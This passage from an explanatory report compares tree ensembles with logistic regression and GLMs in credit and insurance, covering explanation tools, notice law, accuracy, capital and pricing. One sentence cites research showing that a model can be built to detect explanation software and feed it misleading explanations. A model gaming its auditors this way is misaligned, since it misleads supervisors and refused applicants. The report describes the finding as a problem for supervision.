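LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction with a second, simpler model. The software generates artificial applicants at random, scores them with the ensemble, and gives more weight to those who resemble the real applicant. It then fits a linear model with a few variables to these scores and presents the coefficients as the explanation.

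Each run of LIME generates new artificial applicants, so the explanation can change even when the applicant and the ensemble stay the same. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (*Statistical stability indices for LIME*, 2020) tested this on 56,311 loan records from Italian financial institutions, about 3% of them bad loans. They trained a boosted model on 20 variables, ran LIME ten times on the same borrower, and kept the seven most important variables from each run. They compared every pair of runs to see whether the variables were the same and whether the confidence intervals of their coefficients overlapped.

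LIME's explanations were stable when its settings were well chosen, and the main variables, a credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments, made economic sense. When two technical settings were badly chosen, each run gave a different explanation. The detailed example covers a single borrower, whom the model correctly classed as a good payer, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it would affect refused applicants. In a separate trial with 100 variables, LIME rated nearly all of them about equally important, which would be useless in a refusal notice.

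A lender can detect instability in LIME's explanations by repeating the run, but Visani and colleagues point out that a stable explanation may still describe the ensemble poorly. Nair and colleagues add that LIME is unsuitable when the refused applicant is far from the reference, because a linear approximation around one may not hold at the other. Baseline Shapley has neither problem, because it involves no random draws once the lender has chosen the reference and it uses the model's own predictions instead of a linear approximation.

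### Tests on credit models

The broadest test of commercial explanation tools is a project by the research organisation FinRegLab and two Stanford professors, reported in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave seven technology companies the same four card-lending models to explain, and tested open-source tools themselves. The models were a logistic regression, a small neural network, XGBoost and a large neural network with hundreds of variables, all trained on a representative sample of US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. Some companies also contributed their own models, including a random forest.

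Nobody knows the true reasons behind a complex model's prediction, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. They changed the variables that a tool had named and recorded how far the prediction moved, then did the same with randomly chosen variables and with variables closely correlated with the named ones. If a tool is good, changing the variables it named should move the prediction further than changing the others.

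FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that some tools passed and others did not. Changing the variables named by the best tools affected the prediction more than changing the alternatives. With the worst tools, the effect was smaller and the prediction sometimes moved in an unexpected direction. The difference between good and bad tools was largest on complex models. Many tools based on Shapley values did well, but some did badly, perhaps because they differed in implementation and in how they sampled reference data. A lender therefore has to test the particular tool on its own model rather than rely on the method's name.

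The better tools also tended to agree with one another, though less so on complex models. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers grouped related variables, for instance by treating payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as one "delinquency" category. However, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, note that a large contribution from "revolving credit" doesn't show whether the lender should cite high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. A lender also can't generally get a group's Shapley value by adding up TreeSHAP's values for the variables in it, and has to compute it for the group as a whole.

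Explanation methods also disagree outside this project. *Explanation Quality, Counterfactual Alternatives, and Prototypes*, a chapter of an online textbook, cites Krishna and colleagues (2024) on methods that contradict each other about the same prediction. It also cites Slack and colleagues (2020), who showed that a model can be built to detect explanation software and make it produce misleading explanations. This is awkward for a supervisor, because a lender with something to hide controls both the model and the explanation software.

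Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three published criteria for judging explanations can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. One criterion is whether the named variables alone are enough to produce the prediction, and another is whether removing them changes the prediction. Suppose a model assigns a high risk to anyone with either a bankruptcy or three missed payments, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy fully meets the first criterion but fails the second, because the missed payments keep the risk high.

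### Do Shapley-based reasons satisfy the law?

US lenders may choose their own method, so the legal question is mostly whether Shapley values identify the principal reasons for a refusal. According to work from 2026, the difficulty comes more from the choices made around the ensemble than from its accuracy.

Sudjianto and Burakov trained boosted trees on simulated credit files with a known formula for default risk. They refused the riskiest 20% of applicants and explained 400 refusals in each of five simulated data sets, comparing each refused applicant with a random sample of 50 people who had only just passed. When they replaced the trees with the true risk formula and kept the same 50 people, the leading reason stayed the same for 93% of refusals. When they kept the trees but used the 50 people the trees treated as most similar to the applicant, the leading reason changed for 32%.

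One simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. When the applicant was compared with the random near-passers, who also used 53% of their limits on average, delinquency contributed 1.87 to the log-odds and revolving credit contributed −0.07. The more similar group also all had delinquencies but used only 27% of their limits. Compared with that group, revolving credit contributed the most, at 1.14, and delinquency contributed 0.61. The researchers chose this case because the change was so large.

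The scorecard at the start of this section has the same weakness, so these results don't count against ensembles alone. The experiment didn't include a linear model, so we can't tell from it how much of the 32% comes from the trees. With either kind of model, a lender could avoid arbitrary changes by setting a reference policy in advance and documenting the reason for choosing it.

Interactions between features raise a problem that a plain linear model doesn't have. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would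 have lowered the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the utilisation figure was a reporting error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking variables by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve this. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is adverse, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and its purposes support some choices of reference but leave the treatment of interactions unresolved. In their example, though, a notice with four reasons would have named all four factors. The problem is more serious for models with many inputs, and it also arises in linear models if the analyst adds interactions as engineered features.

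A more specific notice might mention the combination of factors. FinRegLab describes a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the mortgage is large. A lender could disclose both facts together, but the applicant might then pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans as a result. Since a notice doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, naming the two separately is probably enough for now.

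### Readable models or constrained ensembles?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against post-hoc explanations in 2019, arguing that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly. An explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be as complex as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell which. Rudin also argued that readable models can often match the accuracy of complex ones on structured data with meaningful variables, so there may be nothing to gain by accepting this risk. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, from the same online textbook, similarly advises lenders to use a readable model by default, provided its AUC is only slightly lower.

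The first part of Rudin's argument applies fully to LIME, which replaces the ensemble with an approximation. It is weaker against Baseline Shapley, which runs the ensemble itself on each hybrid and then summarises the results. The summary leaves out the interactions, but a refusal notice from a scorecard is also a summary, giving perhaps four reasons out of a dozen variables. However, an outsider can recompute everything with a scorecard, whereas with an ensemble the applicant and usually the supervisor must trust the lender's choice of reference, its software and its tests.

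Defenders of ensembles reply that lenders can remove the worst surprises by constraining the model. A monotonic constraint allows predicted risk to move in only one direction as a variable increases, so more arrears, for example, can never lower it. When the software builds a tree, it rejects any split that would give borrowers with more arrears a lower risk than otherwise identical borrowers with fewer. If every tree in a boosted model satisfies the constraint, their sum does too.

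The constraint also makes the reasons more sensible. If an applicant has fewer arrears than the reference, switching to the applicant's value can't raise the risk, whatever order the features are switched in, so the Shapley value for arrears can't be adverse. Odd reasons do occur without such a constraint. The simulated applicant with the $30,809 limit had a credit file more than 24 years old, yet file age was the second-largest adverse factor in the comparison with the random near-passers, whose files averaged under seven years. Sudjianto and Burakov had built this pattern into the data by making young files less risky at high utilisation. A constraint that older files never raise risk would have stopped file age from counting against the applicant in a comparison with any reference whose file was younger.

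In the simulation by Nair and colleagues, the constraints did not reduce accuracy. A neural network constrained on six of its ten variables had a test AUC of 0.797, against 0.787 without constraints. This is only weak evidence that the same would hold for tree ensembles on real loans, because the data were simulated, the test set had 5,000 records and the model was not a tree ensemble. Some variables also shouldn't be constrained. FinRegLab notes that people with average credit utilisation may be safer than both heavy users and those who almost never use credit.

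Nair and colleagues also object that tree predictions jump at each split, even with constraints. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of a split can get different decisions, which are hard to justify to the person refused. The jumps may be small in a large ensemble. They make the same objection to scorecards with binned variables, where someone with 71% utilisation can score many points lower than someone with 69%, so the jumps are no reason to prefer the scorecard.

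A logistic regression is not completely transparent either. FinRegLab describes a developer who has four similar measures of an applicant's highest card limit and keeps two. Their coefficients are easy to read, but the developer may not know what each measure captures, and developers seldom document why they dropped the others.

A constrained ensemble can probably meet the current US notice duty if the lender uses a fixed reference near the passing score and tested Shapley software. Rudin's position is still the better default where the accuracy gap is small, because an ensemble would then bring extra testing and the unresolved question of interactions for almost no benefit.

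### Adoption and cost

Many lenders already use machine learning to decide applications, affecting hundreds of thousands of consumers and small business owners a week by FinRegLab's 2023 estimate. Banks have adopted it more slowly in underwriting than in fraud detection, though some are now adapting their procedures. FinRegLab's 2026 framework, which draws on discussions with large banks, reports that most lenders combine limits on the model's structure with post-hoc tools, but the balance varies widely. Some vendors and lenders severely restrict complexity as a matter of policy, while others test how much each restriction reduces accuracy. Banks also tend to use fewer inputs than other lenders, some of which use models with thousands.

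Part of the extra cost is for staff with machine learning experience outside the development team, because people who did not build the model must be able to challenge its design. They also have to validate the explanation tool, and the bank needs controls on the quality of every input, in the training data and in daily use. Older computer systems add to the work if programmers must rewrite the scoring formula by hand each time it moves between systems. Buying a model from a vendor saves some of this effort, but the bank still needs staff who can question the vendor's choices.

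Some of the cost replaces work that linear models require. Lenders with logistic regressions often add credit rules for patterns the model can't represent, or build separate scorecards for different groups of borrowers. FinRegLab describes the manual search for such groups as laborious and prone to error. An ensemble finds many of these patterns automatically, and its developers have fewer decisions to document. Much of the remaining cost is the same for a thousand applications as for a million, so it is a bigger obstacle for a small lender.

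## How much accuracy do tree ensembles gain in lending?

On mostly public credit data, the best tree ensembles beat a plain logistic regression by about 0.035 in AUC. At two Scandinavian lenders, the lead was less than 0.01. These results differ partly because of the linear model used as the baseline and partly because of how much information the data already contain about each borrower. Even a small lead can be worth a lot of money to a lender with many applicants, but only if it appears near the cut-off the lender uses.

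### Benchmarks on credit data

In a large 2003 comparison of credit scoring methods, Bart Baesens and colleagues found that logistic regression did nearly as well as the complex methods of the time, which did not yet include random forests or gradient boosting. In 2015, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 classifiers and found that ensembles had a clearer advantage. Björn Gunnarsson and colleagues added deep neural networks in 2021 and found that boosted trees still did better on ordinary tables of borrower data. They thought deep learning was more useful for extracting information from other kinds of data, such as text.

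*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, May 2026), the latest benchmark in this line of research, tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loans, most of them public. It used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.7147 and the random forest 0.7385. Among the boosting programs, XGBoost reached 0.7253, LightGBM 0.7472 and CatBoost 0.7496, so boosting's lead over logistic regression ranged from 0.011 to 0.035. The study tried only 20 combinations of settings for each program, and a longer search might have improved XGBoost's result.

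The logistic regression in this benchmark was a fairly weak baseline. The researchers filled in missing values, put the numerical variables on a common scale and turned categories into yes-no features, but they did not bin variables or add interactions. When a data set had more than 99 features, the researchers replaced them with at most 99 weighted combinations of the originals, which may have made the ensembles less accurate. A tree splits on one feature at a time, so it can't easily find a threshold in income once income is spread over many combinations.

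The ensembles' lead also varied between data sets. In a rank test of four selected methods, CatBoost was not significantly better than logistic regression. With 14 data sets, such a test can detect only fairly consistent differences, so this result is weak evidence that the two methods perform equally well.

The most accurate method was TabPFN-3, a neural network that its developers pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. A lender gives it past loans with known outcomes along with new applications, and it predicts the new outcomes without further training. Its average AUC was 0.7644, and it beat logistic regression on all 14 data sets and CatBoost on 13. CatBoost did better only on data from the lender Home Credit, which covers 307,511 loans. Using TabPFN-3 as the benchmark widens the AUC gap that a linear model must close from 0.035 to 0.050.

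### Results from lenders' own loan books

Public data sets rarely include the linear model that a lender uses. *Explainable artificial intelligence for credit scoring in banking* (Melsom, Vennerød and colleagues, 2022) compares LightGBM with the logistic regression used by the Norwegian savings bank Sparebanken Møre. The bank had chosen its variables carefully, capped extreme values and taken roots of the amounts, so that one more krone of arrears mattered less when arrears were already high. Its model had an AUC of 0.927, against 0.936 for LightGBM.

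| Study | Data | Linear baseline | Test | Linear AUC | Ensemble AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baesens and colleagues | 14 data sets, mostly public | Unbinned variables | Five-fold cross-validation | 0.7147 | 0.7496 (CatBoost) | 0.0349 |
| Rubachev and colleagues | Loan-default data in *TabReD* | Linear model | Later period | 0.8168 | 0.8670 (XGBoost) | 0.0502 |
| Melsom and colleagues | 50,000 monthly customer records, Norway | The bank's own model | Random fifth of records | 0.927 | 0.936 (LightGBM) | 0.009 |
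| Brunholm and colleagues | Nykredit's loan book, Denmark | Three selected variables | Other borrowers, same period | 0.8902 | 0.8940 (XGBoost) | 0.0038 |

Even the Norwegian lead of 0.009 may overstate the ensemble's advantage. LightGBM used more variables than the bank's model, which Melsom and colleagues consider a key reason for its lead. The test set contained only 200 defaults, so the standard error of each AUC is about 0.012 by the usual approximation. Both models scored the same customers, so some of this error cancels out in the comparison, but chance could still explain the lead. The researchers also split the data by record, with each record covering one customer in one month. The same customer could therefore appear in both the training and test data, which tends to favor the more flexible model.

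The size of the gain depends on the metric. LightGBM's AUC was 1% higher than the logistic regression's, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 23% higher (0.243 against 0.198). The precision-recall curve shows what share of flagged customers default as the lender flags more customers. When defaults are rare, the area under this curve gives more weight to the riskiest customers than the AUC does.

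The larger percentages in the literature warrant caution. Central Banking's *Paper offers method for evaluating machine learning models* quotes a Bank of Spain paper on gains in classification power of "up to 20%", but adds that the advantage holds only up to a certain point. *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default* (Alonso and Carbó, 2021), a later study using data from a major Spanish bank, found that machine learning models predicted better than traditional ones, but that the more complex algorithms were not necessarily the best.

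### Does the gap shrink on large, well-prepared data?

Tree ensembles seem to need a lot of data before they pull ahead, so having more loans may widen the gap rather than shrink it. When Baesens and colleagues cut nine of their data sets to 750 loans each, CatBoost's average AUC was 0.677 and logistic regression's was 0.673. That lead of 0.004 is far smaller than the 0.035 they found on the 14 full data sets, though the smaller test used somewhat different data and untuned models.

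The number of defaults matters as well as the number of loans. In a second experiment, the researchers gradually removed defaulters from six large data sets. When 15% of the remaining borrowers defaulted, CatBoost led logistic regression by 0.770 to 0.716. At a default rate of 0.25%, it was slightly behind, at 0.683 against 0.689. At that rate, their Taiwanese credit card data set of 30,000 customers would have only about 59 defaulters left. A boosted model must learn thresholds and interactions from these few cases, while a logistic regression estimates only one weight per variable.

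This matters for banks that lend mainly to safe companies, because they may have very few defaults even in a large loan book. Such a bank could reasonably keep its linear model even if accuracy were its only concern. But real low-default loan books differ from an ordinary one with most of the defaulters deleted, so the point at which logistic regression catches up will vary. The two best pretrained models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, also stayed well ahead at the lowest default rate, with AUCs of 0.718 and 0.715.

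Better information about each borrower seems to shrink the gap. Moscatelli, Narizzano and colleagues at the Bank of Italy found, in *Corporate default forecasting with machine learning*, substantial gains over logistic regression when the models had only limited information, such as companies' financial ratios. The gains shrank when they added high-quality data on how the companies were handling their existing loans, and were negligible when the data set was small. The Bank of Italy's system for rating companies still relies on a logistic regression, with machine learning components for some variables.

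The Scandinavian results fit this pattern. Both lenders had records of how existing customers handled their money, and both linear models had AUCs of around 0.9. If current arrears and low deposits identify most future defaulters, an ensemble can find few more. Applicants who are new to the lender have no such record, so an ensemble may improve accuracy more in deciding new applications than in monitoring existing loans.

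There are exceptions. The *TabReD* data come from industry and include many prepared features, yet XGBoost led by 0.05. In the journal version of the Spanish study, Alonso-Robisco and Carbó report that machine learning models did better even with relatively little data. A lender therefore can't infer its own gap from the size or quality of its data, and has to build both models and compare them.

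### Hand's argument that the progress is an illusion

The statistician David Hand, the best-known sceptic, argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that simple methods usually perform almost as well as sophisticated ones, and that uncertainties normally left out of comparisons may outweigh the remaining difference.

Part of the argument is that a simple model captures the main patterns and each refinement adds less than the one before. A related idea is the "flat maximum effect", which means that many different sets of weights rank people in nearly the same way. For example, suppose two variables are on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.5. A score that weights them equally has a correlation of 0.98 with a score that gives the first variable twice the weight of the second, so working hard to find the best weights may change few decisions.

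A tree ensemble's advantage in a test may shrink in real use. Populations drift, and a flexible model may have learned details of the old population that no longer apply. In Hand's example with personal loans, a tree began with lower losses than a linear classifier but lost some of its advantage on later customers. Lenders also see repayment only for applicants they approved, so they train and test their models on a selected group. The definition of default is also partly arbitrary, so a model that is slightly better at predicting payments 90 days late may not be better at predicting the losses the lender cares about.

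Hand also suspected that many comparisons were unfair, because researchers know their own new method well and put less effort into the old one. The computer scientist Robert Holte largely agreed. In *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006), he gave further evidence of diminishing returns and recommended seriously considering simple rules in any application. However, in *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand accepted fellow commentator Jerome Friedman's point that the field had recently made substantial advances.

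The evidence still supports the criticism of weak baselines. The gap was 0.035 against logistic regressions with little preparation and 0.009 against a model a bank had developed for its own use. These results come from different data, so the baseline may explain only part of the difference.

The claim that drift wipes out the gains has less support. XGBoost kept about three quarters of its small lead in the Danish data when tested on later borrowers, and its lead of 0.05 in *TabReD* was measured on later loans. Hand's example also used a single tree, which is less stable than an ensemble. But most credit benchmarks, including the one by Baesens and colleagues, still use random splits, so they can't show whether the gains survive drift.

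A severe crisis could be a harder test than ordinary drift. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default*, trained models on US commercial mortgages from before 2008 and tested them through the financial crisis, then did the same for the pandemic. In the neural network, a property's income was consistently a more important predictor of default than the loan's size relative to the property's value. Random forests, boosted trees and linear models did not reliably reproduce this ranking. This is evidence about which variables the models rely on, not how accurate they are, but a lender that gives reasons for its decisions also needs those reasons to be stable.

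Hand was therefore right about many reported gains but too pessimistic about the best current methods. His argument is strongest where the lead is around 0.01 or less, because a different definition of default or a different sample of borrowers could then matter as much as the choice of model.

### Defaults avoided at a fixed approval rate

To see what a difference in AUC is worth, suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 would default, and approves 80%. Assume that the model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 among the payers, and another of the same width among the defaulters, with its centre d higher. The AUC then determines d:

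$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The averages from the 2026 benchmark give a d of 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.95 for CatBoost. The lender refuses everyone with a score above a cut-off c, which it sets so that it refuses a fifth of all applicants:

$$0.9\,[1-\Phi(c)]+0.1\,[1-\Phi(c-d)]=0.2$$

With logistic regression (c = 0.94), the lender refuses 444 of the future defaulters and approves the other 556. With CatBoost (c = 0.97), it refuses 495 and approves 505, which means 51 fewer defaults (9%) for the same total number of approvals. TabPFN-3 would reduce defaults further, to 483.

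Now suppose the lender loses 5,000 euros on each default and earns 500 euros on each repaid loan. CatBoost replaces 51 defaulters with 51 borrowers who repay, which is worth 51 × 5,500, or about 280,000 euros. The lender could instead keep defaults at 556 and make about 8,320 loans rather than 8,000. The additional 320 loans would earn about 160,000 euros, so in this example avoiding defaults is more profitable than expanding.

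These amounts grow in proportion to the number of applicants, unlike much of the cost of an ensemble. A lender with 500 applicants would gain about 14,000 euros a year, which would not pay for one specialist. For a lender with a million applicants, the same difference in AUC would be worth 28 million euros a year.

The calculation assumes a smooth advantage at every cut-off, which isn't always true of real models. For example, if the Norwegian bank Sparebanken Møre had refused every customer with a predicted default risk above 2%, its logistic regression would have refused 1,684 of the 10,000 in the test set, including 174 of the 200 who defaulted. LightGBM would have caught 14 more defaulters, but only by refusing 876 more customers.

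A fairer comparison uses cut-offs that refuse similar numbers of people. With a cut-off of 5%, LightGBM would have refused 1,627 customers, of whom 170 defaulted. The logistic regression's result was almost the same, with 174 defaults among 1,684 refused customers. So at an approval rate of about 83%, LightGBM would not have avoided any more defaults, despite its higher AUC. Its larger lead in the precision-recall measure suggests that it may do better among the riskiest customers, which would help a lender that refuses only a few people.

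Two models with similar AUCs can still give the same person very different risk estimates. Melsom and colleagues describe a customer with low deposits and little wealth who later defaulted. LightGBM had estimated the risk of default at 31.3%, and the logistic regression at 0.33%. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a mistake by the linear model, so it isn't typical.

The AUC averages over cut-offs that no lender would use, so some researchers score models by profit or by the cost of wrong decisions instead. Dumitrescu and colleagues do this for a logistic regression with rules taken from trees. A lender can do much the same by counting defaults at its own approval rate.

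### Regulatory capital

Banks that use their own default estimates to calculate required capital can also gain by holding less of it. Alonso and Carbó estimated that using XGBoost instead of a simpler model such as Lasso, a regression that sets the weights of unhelpful variables to zero, could reduce a bank's capital requirement by 12.4% to 17%. This effect is much larger than most differences in AUC would suggest.

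It is possible because required capital rises with the estimated risk of default, but less and less steeply. For mortgages, the international formula for the capital required per euro lent is

$$K=\text{LGD}\times\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)+\sqrt{0.15}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{0.85}}\right)-p\right]$$

where p is the estimated probability of default, LGD is the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The first term in the brackets is the default rate in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. The formula then subtracts the ordinary default rate, because banks are supposed to cover expected losses separately.

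Suppose a bank has 100 million euros of mortgages with a loss given default of 20%, and its linear model gives every borrower a 3% risk of default. The formula requires 3.98 million euros of capital. A more accurate model finds that half of the borrowers have a risk of 1% and the other half 5%. The bank would then need capital of 2.01% on the safer half and 5.27% on the riskier half, or 3.64 million euros in total. That is about 9% less capital for the same loans and the same expected number of defaults.

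Lower capital requirements save the bank money because capital is expensive, but they are less clearly good for a supervisor, since the bank has a thinner cushion against losses. The old model may have required more capital than the rules intended, but if the new estimates are wrong, the bank is undercapitalised. This gives supervisors another reason to insist that an ensemble's performance justify its complexity. The EU is also phasing in a floor on the capital requirements that banks calculate with their own models, so a bank near this floor would save less.

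The level of the estimates matters as much here as the ranking. Averaged over the 14 data sets in the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, logistic regression's predicted default rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual rate, while CatBoost's was 1.27 points too high and TabPFN-3's was 1.42 points too low. A bank that put TabPFN-3's raw predictions into the capital formula would therefore save capital partly because those predictions are too low. Banks can rescale the predictions to match observed default rates, and many already do so as a separate step, but the correction is uncertain when there are very few defaults.

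### Which borrowers gain and lose

A more accurate model changes who gets cheap credit, even if the average borrower pays the same. Suppose a linear model gives two borrowers a 4% risk of default each, and an ensemble gives one 2% and the other 6%. If the lender loses 40% of a loan at default and charges for expected losses, both borrowers pay 1.6 percentage points of interest for their risk under the linear model. Under the ensemble, the first pays 0.8 points and the second pays 2.4.

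Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, studied which borrowers gain and which lose when lenders switch to machine learning. They predicted defaults on US mortgages with logistic regressions and a random forest, and compared the predictions for each borrower. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch. When the researchers put the predictions into a simple model of competing lenders, differences in interest rates increased, both between racial and ethnic groups and within them.

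Such a result has two possible explanations. The flexible model may infer a borrower's race from other variables, such as a combination of income, location and loan size, and use it even though the lender left race out. The researchers call this triangulation. Or the model may fit the relationship between ordinary variables and default more closely. For example, risk may rise faster at low incomes than a linear model predicts. Capturing that pattern would raise the predicted risk of any group with more low-income borrowers. Fuster and colleagues attribute the changes in interest rates mainly to this second explanation.

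This makes the problem harder to fix, because a lender can't remove most of the effect by searching the model for hidden stand-ins for race. Using a linear model doesn't guarantee that the lender will avoid the effect either, because engineered features that capture the same curves and thresholds will probably raise and lower many of the same people's rates. The lender could more easily see which feature was responsible, but would still have to decide whether the gain in accuracy justified the difference in prices.

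More accurate ratings also benefit some companies more than others. Moscatelli and colleagues simulated lending with ratings from machine learning and found that credit losses fell and a larger share of credit went to safer and larger firms. This benefits lenders and firms that a simpler model had rated as too risky. Small firms as a group could find it harder to borrow, even though the ratings were more accurate on average.

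## How much do they gain in insurance, medicine and criminal justice?

On five public motor insurance portfolios, boosted trees had 1% to 15% lower deviance than a plain GLM. Most of these reductions are numerically small, but they can accompany large differences in price. In medicine, machine learning had no average advantage over logistic regression in the fairest comparisons. In criminal justice, a linear model with two variables predicted reoffending about as well as a widely used commercial tool.

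### Why deviance moves so little

Most drivers file no claim in a given year, and chance largely determines who does. Researchers usually test claim models on a set of French motor liability policies. *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights* (2025) describes a version in which 610,206 training policies produced 23,738 claims, or about 7 per 100 years of cover. Even a perfect model could only estimate each driver's risk, say 5% for one and 10% for another, and most drivers at either level would file nothing.

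For claim counts, insurers use the Poisson deviance, to which a policy with y claims and a predicted number μ contributes

$$2\left[y\ln\frac{y}{\mu}-(y-\mu)\right]$$

where the first term is zero if there were no claims. Suppose half of an insurer's drivers file 0.05 claims a year on average and the other half file 0.10. A model that predicts 0.075 for everyone has an expected deviance of 0.397 per driver. A model with exactly the right rate for each half has 0.389, which is only 2% lower. But at 2,000 euros a claim, the first model leads to a price of 150 euros for all drivers, while the second leads to 100 euros for half of them and 200 for the rest.

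*Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) notes that a reduction of about 1% may therefore be worth a lot of money across a large portfolio. It may also be due to chance, so a single test set is weak evidence. The choice of variables can matter as much as the type of model. In the French data, a cruder GLM that used only some of the variables had a deviance of 0.475, about 4% higher than the 0.457 of a more detailed GLM.

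The cost of a claim is even harder to predict than the number of claims. Only the few policyholders who file claims provide data, and a handful of very large claims can dominate the averages.

### Boosting, forests and GLMs on Belgian data

Henckaerts and colleagues compared the main methods on 1997 data on 163,212 Belgian policyholders, using six-fold cross-validation. In predicting the number of claims, boosting had the lowest deviance in all six runs. The GLM and an additive model, which adds up one learned curve per variable, came next, almost level. The random forest was worse than both, and a single tree was worst.

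So a tree ensemble doesn't always beat a good GLM. This GLM already had carefully chosen bins, a regional effect and an interaction between the driver's age and the car's power.

No method was consistently best at predicting the cost of claims. In five of the six runs, the best boosted model used trees with a single split, which can't represent interactions. With so few claims to learn from, more complicated trees apparently fitted noise.

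### Comparing two tariffs

Deviance is hard to convert into money, so insurers also compare the prices two models produce. Suppose insurer A's GLM gives 2,000 drivers the same price, while insurer B's boosted model splits them into two groups with different prices. For simplicity, assume prices cover only expected claims.

| | Expected claims per driver | A's price | B's price | B's price / A's price | A's loss ratio |
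|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 safer drivers | €150 | €200 | €150 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1,000 riskier drivers | €250 | €200 | €250 | 1.25 | 125% |
| All drivers | €200 | €200 | €200 | 1.00 | 100% |

The loss ratio is claims divided by premiums. Analysts don't know the expected claims, so they sort past policies by the ratio of B's price to A's, divide them into groups of equal size, and calculate A's actual loss ratio in each group. If A's prices were right, every group's loss ratio would be near 100%. If the loss ratio rises from the first group to the last, B's model captures real differences in risk that A's model doesn't.

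A can lose money because of these differences when customers can shop around. If 400 of the safer drivers move to B to save 50 euros each, A collects 1,600 × 200 = 320,000 euros from the remaining drivers and expects to pay 600 × 150 + 1,000 × 250 = 340,000 euros in claims. It could break even by raising its price to 212.50 euros, but this would give the remaining safer drivers another reason to leave. Insurers call this adverse selection, where the less accurate insurer loses the customers it overcharges and keeps those it undercharges.

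Henckaerts and colleagues made this comparison with five groups. The GLM's loss ratio was 84% in the group where boosting cut prices the most and 121% in the group where it raised them the most. The GLM had therefore overcharged the first group and undercharged the last.

But boosting also overcorrected. Its prices in the first group averaged 0.78 times the GLM's, so an insurer that won those customers with boosted prices would have collected roughly 78 euros for every 84 euros of claims. In the three middle groups, the GLM's prices were closer to actual claims than boosting's. An insurer switching to boosting might do better to move its prices only part of the way from the GLM's to the boosted ones.

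The researchers also estimated the profit from using boosting to decide which customers priced by the GLM to keep. They used a version of the Gini index that compares two tariffs, which differs from the version used to rank borrowers. An insurer could keep only the customers whose ratio of new price to old price is below a cut-off. Half the index equals the insurer's average profit from doing this, averaged over all possible cut-offs. With the GLM as the old tariff and boosting as the new one, the index was 6.57%, so the average profit was about 3.3%.

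Some of this benefit comes from having a second model with different errors. With the roles reversed, the index was still 3.93%, so a GLM used to check a boosted tariff would have earned about 2%. The calculation also assumes that insurers can drop customers more freely than they really can. Where filing rules prevent an insurer from selling at boosted prices, it can still use the boosted model internally to find errors in its GLM.

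For half of customers, the GLM and boosted prices were within 12% of each other, and the highest boosted price, 1,138 euros, was below the GLM's highest of 1,230. But the differences were large for some groups. Drivers aged around 75, for example, would have paid about 30% less on average under boosting.

### The French benchmark and newer comparisons

In a broader comparison, *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction*, Chevalier and Côté (2025) tested a GLM without interactions, an additive model without interactions and several boosting programs on five portfolios. The table, calculated from their results, shows how far the deviance for claim counts fell below the GLM's.

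| Portfolio | Policies | Variables | Additive model | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French liability (freMTPL) | 678,013 | 9 | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| freMPL | 165,200 | 9 | 17.2% | 15.2% |
| Belgian liability | 163,212 | 11 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| swauto | 62,436 | 6 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| pg15training | 50,000 | 13 | 1.2% | 4.0% |

CatBoost beat the GLM on all five portfolios, but not every boosting program matched it. Each portfolio had only one random test set, so differences of a few tenths of a percent may be due to chance. None of the models of claim cost explained even 1% of the deviance in the French and Belgian liability data.

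An insurer also needs the predicted total number of claims to be right, since its premiums have to cover all claims. A GLM with the usual settings reproduces the total in its training data, but boosting doesn't guarantee this. On the French liability test data, CatBoost's predicted total was within 0.1% of the actual number, whereas LightGBM's was 54% too low. LightGBM's deviance was as good as CatBoost's, so an analyst who looked only at deviance could have missed the error.

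The 5.9% gain on the French liability data probably overstates the lead over a well-built GLM. *Tab-TRM* (Padayachy et al., 2026) compiles results from several studies that used the same cleaned version of these data and the same test set. In units of 0.01, the deviance was 25.445 with one rate for everyone, 24.102 for a GLM with 50 parameters, 23.956 for an additive model and 23.589 for the best neural network. The network's deviance was only 2.1% below the GLM's. The table includes no tree ensemble, but boosting would have to beat the best networks by a wide margin to reach a 5.9% gain. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) describes both a boosted model and one of these networks as strong on the French data.

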